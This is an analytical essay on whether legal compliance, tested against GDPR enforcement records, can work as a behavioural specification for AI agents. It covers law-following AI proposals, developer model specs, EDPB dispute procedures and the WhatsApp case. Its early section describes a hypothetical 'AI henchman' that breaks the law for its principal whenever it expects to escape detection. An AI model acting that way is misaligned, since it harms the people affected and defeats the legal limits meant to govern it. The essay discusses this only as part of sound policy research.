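# Can "follow the law" guide an AI agent when regulators disagree? The evidence from GDPR enforcement

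## What does it mean to make "follow the law" an AI agent's target?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer for someone, such as looking things up, writing and running software, sending messages, keeping records, and spending money. Many of these actions are illegal in some circumstances when a person takes them. A group of legal scholars and computer scientists has therefore proposed that developers build "law-following AIs", agents designed to obey the law. One of their reasons is that courts and other bodies can settle disputes about what a law requires, whereas morality has no such bodies.

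Experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on handling information about people, offers a way to check that reason. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and public authorities in thirty countries (the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) enforce the same text. They have sometimes judged the same conduct differently, and the regulation includes a formal procedure for settling such disagreements. Their record can therefore help show whether such a procedure produces answers an agent could use.

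### What a specification has to do

Training an AI system to behave well starts with a behavioural specification, a statement of how the system should act that is precise enough for developers to train the system on it and check its conduct against it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a prominent example, a long public document that covers topics from weapons to swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature.

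Reduced to its core, a specification is a function. It takes an action $a$ and the circumstances $c$ and returns a label:

$$S(a,c)\in\{\text{allowed},\ \text{forbidden}\}$$

The label has to be available before the agent acts, since its purpose is to steer the agent's choice. It also should not depend on who assigns it. During training, people or other models grade samples of the agent's behaviour. If two competent graders using the same specification give the same sample opposite grades, the agent learns nothing reliable from that sample, and after deployment nobody can say whether the agent is misbehaving in such cases.

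No real specification labels every action. OpenAI supplements its rules with worked examples and lists of considerations for grey areas, and a designer can add a third label, "ask a human first". Some gaps are therefore tolerable, but it matters how many there are and whether they involve things that agents do every day.

People ask less of the law than this. A company can take legal advice, go ahead, and learn from a judge five years later whether the advice was sound. The ruling is still useful because it settles who pays and serves as a warning to others, but it comes too late to label the action it is about.

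### The case for law over values

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (Fordham Law Review, 2025), is the fullest statement of the proposal. It starts with a loyal agent, which follows the instructions of its principal (whoever it works for) and acts for the principal's benefit. Loyalty alone doesn't determine what the agent does when the principal wants something illegal. What the article calls an "AI henchman" breaks the law when doing so serves the principal and the agent expects to get away with it. A law-following agent refuses illegal orders and also refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

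Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a small set of legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made this unnecessary, since a model can read the statute itself, search the case law, keep track of changes to both and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They want agents to be generally disposed to obey the law, and they want the law to impose duties directly on agents without granting them rights.

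Supporters of this proposal care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. "More niche areas" matter less to them, and they do not insist that agents obey every law. They think the case is strongest where agents exercise government power, and they are open to letting an agent take some legal risk. Data protection is not among their examples of foundational law, so trouble with the GDPR would not defeat the whole proposal. It would still be awkward, because an agent that works with email, customer files or web pages handles information about people almost constantly, and in Europe the GDPR is one of the laws it would encounter most.

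Researchers call an agent intent-aligned if it reliably does what its principal intends, which is no protection when the principal intends harm. The usual supplement is value-alignment, in which the developer adds ethical limits that the principal cannot remove. O'Keefe and colleagues favor law over ethics as the source of limits because value-alignment puts a few companies in charge of everybody's ethics. Their example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and set off a public row about whose values the company had built in.

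In O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, the case for law comes down to four advantages:

- **Legitimacy.** Democratically elected bodies enact laws, whereas a developer's ethical rules have no such backing.
- **Authoritativeness.** Lawyers broadly agree on where to look (constitutions, statutes, case law), and no list of moral texts commands similar recognition.
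- **Precision.** Legal prohibitions, though often vague, tend to be clearer than moral ones about what they require.
- **Resolvability.** When people disagree about what a law means, there are "established processes for authoritatively resolving disputes".

The GDPR does well on legitimacy and authoritativeness. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it through the ordinary legislative procedure, and there is no doubt about which text counts. Its precision is uneven because some of its central provisions require weighing interests, which makes resolvability more important. A vague rule is tolerable if someone with authority can say in good time what it means for the case at hand, and the GDPR record tests this claim.

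The claim is true in a weak form, since law does have procedures for settling disputes about what it requires. To make law usable as a specification, those procedures would also have to reach the disputes that actually arise, finish before agents have taken the disputed action many thousands of times, and produce reasons general enough to classify the next case as lawful or unlawful. Defenders can fairly answer that moral values have no such procedure at all, and that a slow one is better than none. O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge, citing a textbook by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, that applying a written law always requires interpretation, so a legal system with human decision-makers has to remain part of the process.

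### Choices the law leaves to the designer

The proposal belongs to legal alignment, a field that researches how to use legal rules, methods and concepts to decide how AI systems should behave. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. One branch borrows lawyers' methods of interpretation so that a model can make sense of ambiguous instructions. Another borrows legal structures, such as the duties an employee owes an employer. The branch relevant to law-following agents uses the content of the law as the target.

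Kolt and colleagues describe law as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, meaning that compliance is necessary but not sufficient. Law does not address many serious moral questions, and strict obedience is sometimes unjust. Most laws also bind people and companies, not software. Kolt and colleagues' solution is for the designer to have the agent follow the rules that would apply if it were human. An agent that writes advertisements would then avoid fraudulent claims, as an honest copywriter does.

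A designer must still make several decisions before "comply with the law" has a definite meaning. The first on the survey's list is jurisdiction. The designer might choose the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, or where the developer, the deployer, the user or the people affected are. Within Europe, the GDPR solves only part of this problem. Its text is the same in Lisbon and Helsinki, but authorities enforce it country by country, so a designer who has settled on the GDPR must still decide whose reading counts when the readings differ.

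Next come the areas of law to include, from property and tort to criminal and constitutional law, and then the method of interpretation. A textualist stays close to the words of a rule, while a purposivist reads it in the light of what it is for, and the two can label the same act differently. The designer also sets a level of assurance. That can be a formal guarantee of compliance or a probabilistic specification, for instance that the agent may act only if the chance of illegality is below one per cent. A threshold like that needs a fact for the percentage to be about. If two authorities have ruled in opposite ways, the designer must first say whose ruling the agent is estimating. (The survey adds a choice of enforcement mechanism, between technical measures and legal sanctions.)

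Kolt and colleagues know that law is ambiguous and contested. They reply that every set of rules in ordinary language has this problem, including the specifications that AI companies write, and that legal systems at least have partial remedies in precedent, accepted canons of interpretation, and rules about who may make rules. This seems right as a comparison of texts, but it leaves out a difference in who can fix them. OpenAI lists ambiguities "where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior" among its reasons for revising its own specification. A developer that finds such an ambiguity in the GDPR has to wait for somebody else to act.

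### What developers' own rules require

Some developers already include compliance with the law in their model specifications. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with "root" rules at the top that no developer, user or system message can override. These are mostly prohibitions on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm, violate laws or undermine the ranking itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) later announced principles for users under 18, and in March 2026 OpenAI again listed violations of law among the things its hard rules are meant to prevent.

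The wording of OpenAI's legality rule has narrowed. In 2024, *Introducing the Model Spec* said that the model "should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". By February 2025, the rule was that the assistant must not engage in illegal activity, as the blogger thezvi recorded in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The later version focuses on the assistant's own conduct, which matters most for an agent.

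Both versions use the heading "Comply with applicable laws", which leaves the choice of jurisdiction open. OpenAI expects some local variation and promises to be open about significant changes it makes to a model's behaviour because of local laws. It also says the model should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. That rule does not quite fit contested law, because if authorities disagree about the GDPR, the agent has a single principle, "do not violate laws", and two official interpretations of what it forbids.

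Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a document it calls a constitution. According to Kolt and colleagues, the original 2023 version took some of its principles from legal and quasi-legal texts, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, while the 2026 revision no longer incorporates such texts. The revision tries to give more guidance on what to do when values conflict. The survey cites both companies' documents as signs of a general expectation that AI systems will respect the law. It includes OpenAI's because it explicitly requires legal compliance, and both versions of Anthropic's because they incorporate legal principles.

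Writing a rule also does not ensure that an agent will follow the law. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect its specification, and Kolt and colleagues conclude that developers generally do not design current systems to comply with the law.

### The GDPR in a bicycle shop

Suppose a shop in Lyon sells bicycles online and has an AI agent manage its customer records. The names, addresses and purchases in those records are personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Even a customer number counts if someone can trace it to the customer. Almost anything the agent does with the records, including storing them, is "processing".

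The shop is the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how the processing happens. The agent is only a means of processing, so legal responsibility rests with the shop. For the agent, following the GDPR means refusing processing that would put the shop in breach.

Under Article 6 of the regulation, processing is unlawful unless the controller has one of six legal bases for it. The shop needs an address to deliver a bicycle, so it can rely on its contract with the customer. Tax law requires it to keep invoices, and that legal obligation is a second basis. It can ask for consent to send a newsletter. Two more, protecting someone's vital interests and performing a public task, rarely matter to a bicycle shop.

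Now the owner asks the agent to pick out the customers who have spent the most and post them a letter about a new electric model. None of them consented to this, and no contract or statute requires it. What remains is the sixth basis, legitimate interests, which has three conditions:

1. The controller, or a third party, pursues a legitimate interest.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest.
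3. The interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned do not override it.

Under the regulation's preamble, direct marketing may count as a legitimate interest, so the first condition looks easy to meet. The other two require judgement about whether the shop could reach buyers without ranking its customers by spending, whether those customers would expect the ranking, how much they would mind it, and how easily they can opt out. Two careful people can disagree on these questions without misreading the text, but the agent needs a label before it prints the letters.

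A customer's complaint goes to a supervisory authority, the public body that enforces the GDPR in a country. In France this is the CNIL, while Germany has a federal authority and others in its states. The authority can investigate, order the shop to stop, and impose a fine. For a breach of Article 6, the fine can reach €20 million or four per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the shop also sells to customers in Belgium, the Belgian authority may have an interest in the case, and the two would handle it together under a procedure called the one-stop-shop.

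### Five ways for regulators to disagree

A verdict is a formal finding, by an authority or a court, that given conduct is or is not lawful. Guidance, a press statement and silence are not verdicts, although an agent may learn something from each. Imagine that the shop has posted its letters, and that the French and Belgian authorities fall out over the case. They could be disagreeing about any of these:

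1. **The breach.** The French authority concludes that legitimate interests covers the mailing, and the Belgian authority concludes that it does not.
2. **The sanction.** Both find a breach. One would issue a reprimand and the other wants a fine.
3. **Competence.** Each authority believes that the case is its own to decide.
4. **Priorities.** One opens an investigation, while the other has larger cases on its desk and lets the complaint lie.
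5. **The facts.** One believes that the shop sorted customers by what they had spent there, and the other that it guessed their incomes from their postcodes.

The agent gets directly conflicting answers about what to do only when the two authorities disagree about the breach. In the notation above, they then apply different functions, and $S_{\text{FR}}(a,c)\neq S_{\text{BE}}(a,c)$ for the same action in the same circumstances.

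When authorities disagree only about the sanction, both have labelled the mailing forbidden, which is all a law-following agent needs to know. The size of the fine would matter to a henchman, which treats it as the price of breaking the law. Disagreement about the facts is also harmless, because the authorities may agree entirely on the law and be applying it to different circumstances, $c_1$ and $c_2$. An agent with decent logs knows which of the two is true of its own conduct, and therefore which label applies.

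When authorities dispute which of them is competent to decide a case, the case has no label until that dispute is settled. The dispute can hide a disagreement about whether there was a breach, since authorities have more reason to fight over a case when they would decide it differently. The agent's problem then comes from the disagreement about the breach.

Priorities are the least straightforward. An authority that doesn't act on a complaint has not declared the mailing lawful, so the label stays the same, but the agent has no verdict to learn from. Ignoring priorities also has a drawback. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues point to research on what would happen if comprehensive automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of the GDPR, and note that rarely enforced rules could then have effects the legislators never intended. An agent that obeys the text to the letter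 would do much the same, because it would hold the bicycle shop to rules that neither the French nor the Belgian authority had planned to enforce against it.

Real cases often combine these disagreements. In a single document, one authority may object to another's draft decision because it sees an additional breach, doubts an account of the facts and thinks the fine is too low. Counting disputes between authorities will therefore overstate how often an agent would have faced two incompatible answers. It can also miss some incompatible answers, because two authorities may reach opposite conclusions about similar conduct in separate national cases without entering a formal dispute.

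## How does the GDPR turn many authorities' views into one answer?

If the French and Belgian authorities disagree about the bicycle shop's letters, neither can overrule the other on its own. Under the GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), one authority takes charge of the case and drafts a decision. The others may object, and a board of all the authorities votes on any objection that the first one rejects. An investigation of WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, went through all these stages between 2018 and 2021 and then went to court.

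### Choosing a lead authority

The one-stop-shop covers only cross-border processing. Under Article 4 of the GDPR, processing is cross-border if a company carries it out as part of the activities of establishments in more than one EU country. It is also cross-border if the company has a single EU establishment but the processing substantially affects people in more than one EU country, or is likely to. The Lyon shop has one establishment, so selling the occasional bicycle in Belgium may not make its mailing cross-border.

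Article 56 gives the case to the lead authority, the supervisory authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company processes data, and has the power to implement those decisions, that office counts instead. A company with its European head office in Paris could come under the Irish authority because its Dublin office makes its data decisions.

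Any other authority is a concerned authority if the company has an establishment in its country, if the processing substantially affects people living there, or if the authority has received a complaint. For a messaging service with users everywhere, that can mean every authority in the system.

WhatsApp's only EU establishment was in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission led the case. On 10 December 2018, after complaints from users and non-users and a request from the German federal authority, it opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp told people enough about what it did with their data.

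### A draft and four weeks to object

The lead authority investigates and must send a draft decision to the concerned authorities "without delay", though the GDPR does not specify a number of days. The concerned authorities then have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection". The objection must dispute either whether there is a breach or whether the planned measures comply with the GDPR, and it must show that the draft poses significant risks to people's fundamental rights. Comments that do not meet both requirements have no formal effect.

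If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, or considers it irrelevant or poorly reasoned, it must refer the matter to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB consists of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. Its procedures for issuing opinions and settling disputes make up the consistency mechanism.

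If no concerned authority objects to a draft decision in time, the GDPR treats them all as agreeing with it, and the draft binds them as well as the lead authority. An authority that studied the draft and approved of it counts the same as one that never read it. This quickly produces the single label that a specification needs, but the label may rest on one authority's reasoning. A developer who took an unopposed French draft as proof that thirty authorities share the French view would overestimate their agreement.

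The lead authority then issues the decision, and the company must comply in all its EU establishments. If the complaint is dismissed, the authority that received it issues the decision instead, so that a customer in Ghent can challenge the dismissal in a Belgian court.

The Irish authority circulated its draft decision on WhatsApp on 24 December 2020. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021), eight authorities objected: those of France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal, plus Germany's federal authority and the one for the state of Baden-Württemberg. The Irish authority proposed compromises in April 2021. Its explanations persuaded the Italian authority to withdraw one objection, but no compromise satisfied everyone, and in June it referred the remaining objections to the Board.

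Some of the objections were about the size of the fine. Others were about whether WhatsApp had broken the law, and two of these show how authorities reached opposite conclusions from the same documents.

One dispute concerned WhatsApp's privacy notice. Article 13(1)(d) requires a company that relies on legitimate interests to tell people which interests it is pursuing. The notice included entries such as "For providing measurement, analytics, and other business services". An investigator at the Irish authority proposed finding a breach because the notice did not connect the interests to particular uses of data. The authority's decision-maker disagreed and concluded that WhatsApp had complied in full. The Polish and Italian authorities agreed with the investigator. The German federal authority objected that readers could not tell who the "other partners" in the notice were.

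The other concerned people who did not use WhatsApp. Users could let the app search their address books for contacts already on the service, and those address books also contained non-users' numbers. WhatsApp turned each non-user's number into a shortened code, a "lossy hash", that several phone numbers could share. It kept the codes alongside the phone numbers of the users whose address books they came from. The Irish draft treated the codes as anonymous, which would put them outside the GDPR.

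Six authorities objected. The Dutch authority pointed out that a code matched at most 16 phone numbers, not "at least" 16 as in the draft. It calculated that a computer with 2017 hardware could work out the codes for all 54 million Dutch mobile numbers in about three minutes. The Irish authority replied that many of the proposed attacks were circular, since they required the phone number they were supposed to reveal. It added that if anonymity required zero risk, very few processes would achieve it. But it conceded that WhatsApp had not shown the process worked in every case.

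### The vote

Under Article 65, the EDPB has one month to settle a dispute by a two-thirds majority of its members, and can take a second month if the case is complex. If it still hasn't decided, it has two more weeks to do so by a simple majority, with the chair's vote breaking a tie. In theory, then, the board cannot deadlock. Each EU country has one vote, even Germany, which has many authorities. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part without voting.

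While the EDPB deliberates, the authorities involved cannot decide the matter themselves. In the few cases that get this far, the EDPB issues a binding decision, and the lead authority has one month to issue a final decision based on it.

In the WhatsApp case, the EDPB overturned the Irish position on both questions. It instructed the Irish authority to find a breach of Article 13(1)(d), and held that the list of codes, together with the users' phone numbers, was personal data. It also replaced a recommendation in the draft with a finding of breach, added a breach of the general principle of transparency, and cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three.

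The EDPB also required a higher fine. The Irish authority had lowered its proposed range from €75–100 million to €30–50 million after concluding that the codes were anonymous. The EDPB did not name a sum, but it said the fine had to reflect all the breaches and the turnover of the whole corporate group. The final fine was €225 million, as Euronews reported in *Ireland fines WhatsApp €225m for breaking EU data protection rules* (2021).

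| Stage | Limit in the GDPR | WhatsApp case |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and draft | No fixed limit | 10 December 2018 to 24 December 2020 |
| Objections | Four weeks | Until January 2021 |
| Lead authority's reply and referral | No fixed limit | Until 3 June 2021 |
| EDPB decision | One month, extendable by a month, then two weeks | 28 July 2021 |
| Final decision | One month after the EDPB notifies its decision | Public on 2 September 2021 |

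The two stages without a fixed time limit took about 29 of the 33 months. The EU has since adopted extra procedural rules for GDPR enforcement in *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

Part of the reasoning behind the result is general enough for an agent to reuse. A company that relies on legitimate interests must tell people which interest applies to each processing operation, and whose interest it is. An agent drafting a privacy notice could apply this requirement directly.

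The EDPB gave no answer on other points. The German federal authority had argued that WhatsApp had no legal basis under Article 6 for processing the non-users' data. The Irish inquiry had been about transparency, so the file contained too little to settle this, and the EDPB left the draft unchanged. It did the same with a Hungarian objection that WhatsApp was collecting more data than it needed. An agent deciding whether to store such codes would want both questions answered, but the procedure can settle only points that are raised in an objection and that the lead authority's file contains enough information to decide.

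The European Data Protection Board also reserved the right to assess other cases differently, even those involving the same parties. Its reasons bound the Irish authority in this dispute and may be persuasive in later ones, but they are not binding there.

### The challenge in court

WhatsApp challenged the Irish authority's decision before a national court and the EDPB's before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, as MediaLaws' *Judicial Review in Diagonal Composite Procedures after Case C-97/23* recounts. A company might need both challenges because, under the GDPR's preamble, a national court can examine all the facts and law behind a national decision but cannot declare an EDPB decision invalid. If it considers the EDPB decision invalid, it has to refer the question to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

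In December 2022 the General Court refused to hear WhatsApp's case. It regarded the EDPB's decision as an intermediate step and held that WhatsApp could challenge only the final Irish decision, in a national court. The Court of Justice disagreed on 10 February 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026), the EDPB had taken a definitive position on everything referred to it, and the Irish authority had no discretion to change the result. WhatsApp could therefore challenge the EDPB's decision directly, and so can other companies in the same situation.

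Companies have two months to bring a direct challenge, and MediaLaws notes that a company that misses the deadline may also lose the chance to dispute the EDPB decision in a national court. Full review can therefore require two lawsuits at once, and the courts rely on a general duty to cooperate to keep their rulings consistent.

WhatsApp welcomed the ruling and called the EDPB an "unelected authority", The Irish Times reported in *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). The complaint bears on the legitimacy that O'Keefe and colleagues claim for law, since appointed officials, not elected legislators, voted on what the GDPR required of WhatsApp. Judicial review partly addresses this complaint, but it also delays a final decision on what the GDPR required.

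The Court of Justice sent the question of whether WhatsApp had broken the law back to the General Court more than seven years after the Irish inquiry began. Either side can appeal the next judgment on points of law. The EDPB's decision remains valid until a court annuls it, so a law-following agent would treat its findings as the current answer. If the General Court annuls the decision, the annulment will apply retroactively from 2021, and a developer who had trained an agent on those findings would have to check which labels were still valid.

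National courts can also reopen an apparently finished case. In June 2026 the Irish authority was reconsidering its ban on TikTok's data transfers after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). The authority had fined the company €530 million a year earlier.

### Acting before the lead authority does

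Under the urgency procedure in Article 66, a concerned authority can take provisional measures without waiting for a draft, in exceptional circumstances when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. These measures apply only on its own territory and for at most three months. If it wants final measures, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or binding decision, which the EDPB must adopt within two weeks by simple majority. An authority can also request an urgent opinion or binding decision when the competent authority has failed to act in an urgent situation.

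If one authority asks another for help and gets no information within a month, the GDPR presumes that the matter is urgent and allows the requesting authority to adopt a provisional measure. This gives other authorities some leverage over a slow lead authority.

A provisional ban means an agent's specification has to include where the action takes place. For three months, the same processing may be forbidden in Italy while no authority has ruled on it in Austria. An agent can obey both authorities if it knows which country's residents it is dealing with. After three months the ban lapses unless something replaces it, but its expiry is not a finding that the processing was lawful.

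Under Article 64, any authority, the EDPB's chair or the European Commission can ask the EDPB for an opinion on a matter of general application or with effects in more than one country, even if there is no dispute about a particular company. The EDPB has eight weeks, plus six more for a complex subject, and decides by simple majority. Authorities must request an opinion before approving some measures, such as standard contract clauses or codes of conduct.

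These opinions do not bind anyone directly, but if an authority departs from one, the matter can return to the EDPB for a binding decision. The advantage for a developer is that an opinion can come before the conduct in question, but neither a company nor its agent can request one.

Some authorities prefer to go to court themselves. In the leading case, the head of Belgium's privacy commission sued Facebook in September 2015 for using cookies, "Like" buttons and invisible pixels to track people across other websites, including people without Facebook accounts. A Brussels court ruled against Facebook in February 2018. The GDPR began to apply three months later, while the appeal was pending, and Facebook argued that only the Irish authority could now bring such a case.

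The Brussels appeal court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. In *Facebook Ireland and Others* (2021), the Court held that an authority other than the lead can take a cross-border case to its national courts only if the GDPR makes it competent to find a breach itself and it follows the cooperation rules. It is competent, for example, under the urgency procedure or when a case has mainly local effects. An authority that meets both conditions can sue even a company with no establishment in its country. The Belgian authority could continue its case under the older law for breaches before the GDPR applied.

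The Brussels judges also asked whether the outcome of such a lawsuit could stop the lead authority from reaching the opposite conclusion about the same or similar processing. The Court of Justice did not answer. A law-following agent would find this situation hardest, because the national court and the lead authority would disagree about whether the conduct was lawful.

### Where the procedure does not reach

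The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. If such a company has no EU establishment, it has no lead authority, and each national authority has jurisdiction in its own territory. A small software firm in Toronto may have to deal with thirty authorities, whereas Meta deals mainly with one. OpenAI also had no lead authority when the Italian authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023.

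Purely local cases stay with the local authority unless the lead authority chooses to take them over. One example in the GDPR's preamble is a company with offices in several countries whose processing concerns employees in only one of them. A business that operates and sells in a single country falls outside the one-stop-shop. If a bicycle shop in Lyon and another in Ghent each sent the same kind of letter to local customers, the French authority could approve the practice and the Belgian authority could forbid it, and neither would receive a draft decision from the other to object to. They could ask the EDPB for a general opinion but are not required to.

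The one-stop-shop doesn't cover public authorities, or private bodies acting in the public interest, even when their processing affects people abroad. Only their own country's data protection authority can supervise them. This excludes government work, where O'Keefe and colleagues see the strongest case for law-following agents. Tax offices in two countries could deploy the same agent in the same way and get different answers from their national data protection authorities, and neither authority would have a say in the other's decision.

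Civil courts operate separately from the supervisory authorities. Under Article 79, a customer who believes that a company has violated their GDPR rights can sue it without going to an authority first. The customer can usually choose between the courts of a country where the company has an establishment and those of the country where they live. Judges do not send draft decisions to the EDPB. If a related case is already pending elsewhere, the court that received its case later may pause it or, in some circumstances, decline it, but does not have to. The Court of Justice can resolve differences in how national courts interpret the GDPR. Any national court can ask it what the GDPR means, and a court whose judgments cannot be appealed generally must. The Court's interpretation is authoritative, but it comes only after somebody has sued and a judge has referred the question.

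Regulators in other fields also apply the GDPR. In February 2019 the German competition authority ruled that Facebook was abusing its market position by merging user data from different sources. It required Facebook to get explicit consent for this and barred it from excluding users who refused. The Brussels judges noted in *Facebook Ireland and Others* that the authority considered itself competent despite the one-stop-shop. The dispute over its decision later reached the Court of Justice as case C-252/21. Under Articles 60 to 65, data protection authorities have no right to object to a competition authority's draft, and the EDPB has no vote on it.

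## How often do the authorities disagree, and how long does an answer take?

Authorities often use the one-stop-shop where it applies. In 2025 they registered 414 new cross-border cases, started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures and issued 572 final decisions, according to the EDPB's annual report, *Clarity in action*. For 2024, the compliance news site GRIP reported 350 cases in *€1.2 billion in fines levied in 2024 for GDPR breaches*, and another, GRC Report, reported 982 procedures in *EDPB 2024 Annual Report Highlights Efforts in Strengthening Data Protection Across Europe*.

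These numbers show that authorities reach hundreds of joint outcomes a year, almost always without a vote by the EDPB. Dividing one number by another would be a mistake, because a single case can go through several procedures, and a final decision in 2025 may close a case that began years earlier.

### The count of formal disputes

The EDPB (2026) lists its nine earlier rulings on disputed drafts in a footnote to a binding decision from May 2026. They run from November 2020 to August 2023.

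Two more rulings came through the urgency procedure. In July 2021 the EDPB turned down a request from Hamburg's authority for final measures against Facebook, and told the Irish authority to investigate instead. In October 2023 the Norwegian authority had more success against Meta in the EDPB's second urgent decision.

| Year | Binding decisions | Urgent binding decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 | 0 |
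| 2020 | 1 | 0 |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 | 5 | 0 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 |

As JD Supra's *From Consent or Pay to AI Oversight* noted, 2024 was the first year without a binding decision since 2020.

By November 2023, lead authorities had issued about 1,500 draft decisions, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Nine of these drafts, or about 0.6 per cent, led to disputes, and in all nine the EDPB told the lead authority to change its draft.

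### Explanations for the quiet years

The EDPB's annual report presents the absence of binding decisions in 2025 as "progress in building consensus and cooperation". This interpretation has some merit. One-stop-shop procedures rose by about a third between 2024 and 2025 while formal disputes stayed at zero, so a general slowdown in joint work can't explain the lack of disputes.

But at least one dispute was already under way in 2025. In August 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy campaign group, complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of an individual about cookie banners on the website of VRT, a Belgian public broadcaster. The Belgian authority led the case and proposed dismissing the complaint as an abuse of the right to complain. The Austrian authority objected on 22 September 2025, and on 17 October the Belgian authority declined to follow the objection. The file was not complete until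 31 March 2026, so the decision fell in 2026 and is not in the 2025 count.

More cooperation between the two authorities might not have helped. A Brussels court had quashed an earlier Belgian decision because it had not found an abuse in a very similar noyb case. The Belgian authority told the EDPB that it would not follow the objection because Belgian and Austrian courts had disagreed on the question. The EDPB (2026) announced that Belgium must examine the merits of the complaint. Nearly five years after noyb filed the complaint, the authorities still had not decided whether the banners were lawful.

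Compromise can also keep a disagreement out of the count of formal disputes. Authorities told the Commission about 289 formal objections, 101 of them raised by German authorities. They reached consensus on only 15 per cent of the German objections but on all of those from Poland. A compromise gives the company one answer, though the authorities may still read the law differently. One authority may have accepted a weaker finding because a formal dispute would take months of staff time. The Commission warned that each dispute uses significant resources and delays a remedy, and it proposed new procedural rules partly to reduce the number of cases that reach the EDPB. Because reducing disputes is a policy aim, a fall in their number is a poor measure of agreement.

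Other disagreements never develop because a case ends early. Authorities have resolved over 20,000 complaints through amicable settlement, most commonly in Austria, Hungary, Luxembourg and Ireland. A settlement may satisfy the customer, but it generally leaves no finding on whether the conduct was lawful. Ireland's authority, which leads many of the cases against large technology companies, received 11,091 new cases in 2024. Of these, 2,673 went on to complaint handling, according to *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The authority concluded 145 valid cross-border complaints as lead authority that year.

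The authorities may never open some cases because they lack staff. In July 2026 they warned that a growing number of complex complaints, due partly to the use of AI, was straining their resources and making it harder to do all their work. Europrivacy (2026), a certification scheme that republishes EDPB news, published the statement.

Another explanation, more favourable to the EDPB, is that authorities followed its opinions and so settled some disagreements before anyone drafted a decision. In 2024 it adopted eight opinions on general questions, including the use of personal data to train AI models, to ensure what it calls "consistency prior to enforcement". The published figures cannot show how much of the fall in disputes came from these opinions and how much from compromise or from cases that never produced a draft.

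### Why the dispute rate does not measure agreement

A disagreement has to pass several stages before the EDPB votes on it. For any given conduct, the chance of a vote is roughly:

$$P(\text{vote})=P(\text{draft})\times P(\text{objection}\mid\text{draft})\times P(\text{no compromise}\mid\text{objection})$$

Disagreement about whether the conduct is lawful mainly affects the middle term. The product is zero if no draft circulates or if authorities always compromise, however much they disagree.

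The middle term is also an imperfect measure. Some objections concern only the fine or the corrective order, and an authority that lacks the staff to study a draft may never object to it. Authorities from nine of the 27 EU countries have raised no objections. The Commission reported that smaller authorities struggle to participate fully in the EDPB's work.

Even so, objections show the scale of disagreement better than votes do. If each of the 289 objections had concerned a different draft, about 19 per cent of the 1,500 drafts would have drawn one. The true share must be lower, because eight authorities objected to the WhatsApp draft alone. Formal objections are therefore probably uncommon in cross-border cases, but far more common than one would guess from the 0.6 per cent figure.

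*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) uses GDPRxiv, a public collection with 4,206 enforcement decisions from the regulation's first five years. In that time, the EDPB settled only eight disputes over draft decisions. That count excludes purely national cases, so it misses any contradictions between them.

In June 2026 the EDPB opened an online form for reporting cases where national authorities interpret the GDPR differently from one another or from the EDPB. It will not answer individual reports, but its members will discuss them and consider what to do. The reports may eventually be more useful to developers than the count of votes, although the people who submit them are not a representative sample either.

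### Fines and compliance across countries

Enforcement varies enormously between countries. These are some of the EDPB's figures for 2025, with averages calculated from them:

| Country | Fines | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
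| Romania | 102 | €437,000 | €4,300 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €469,000 | €865 |

(The report gives the total for all countries as €1.146 billion in the text, while its country figures add up to €1.161 billion.)

Neither the number of fines nor their total value shows whether Slovakia or Ireland reads the GDPR more strictly, because both also depend on which organisations each authority handles. Nearly all of Ireland's total came from one €530 million fine on TikTok, whose case went to Ireland as lead authority. Ireland has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, including eight of the ten largest, according to the law firm DLA Piper's annual survey of GDPR fines (2026), and the same arrangement explains much of that record. Slovakia could apply the same reading of the law to smaller organisations and issue hundreds of small fines.

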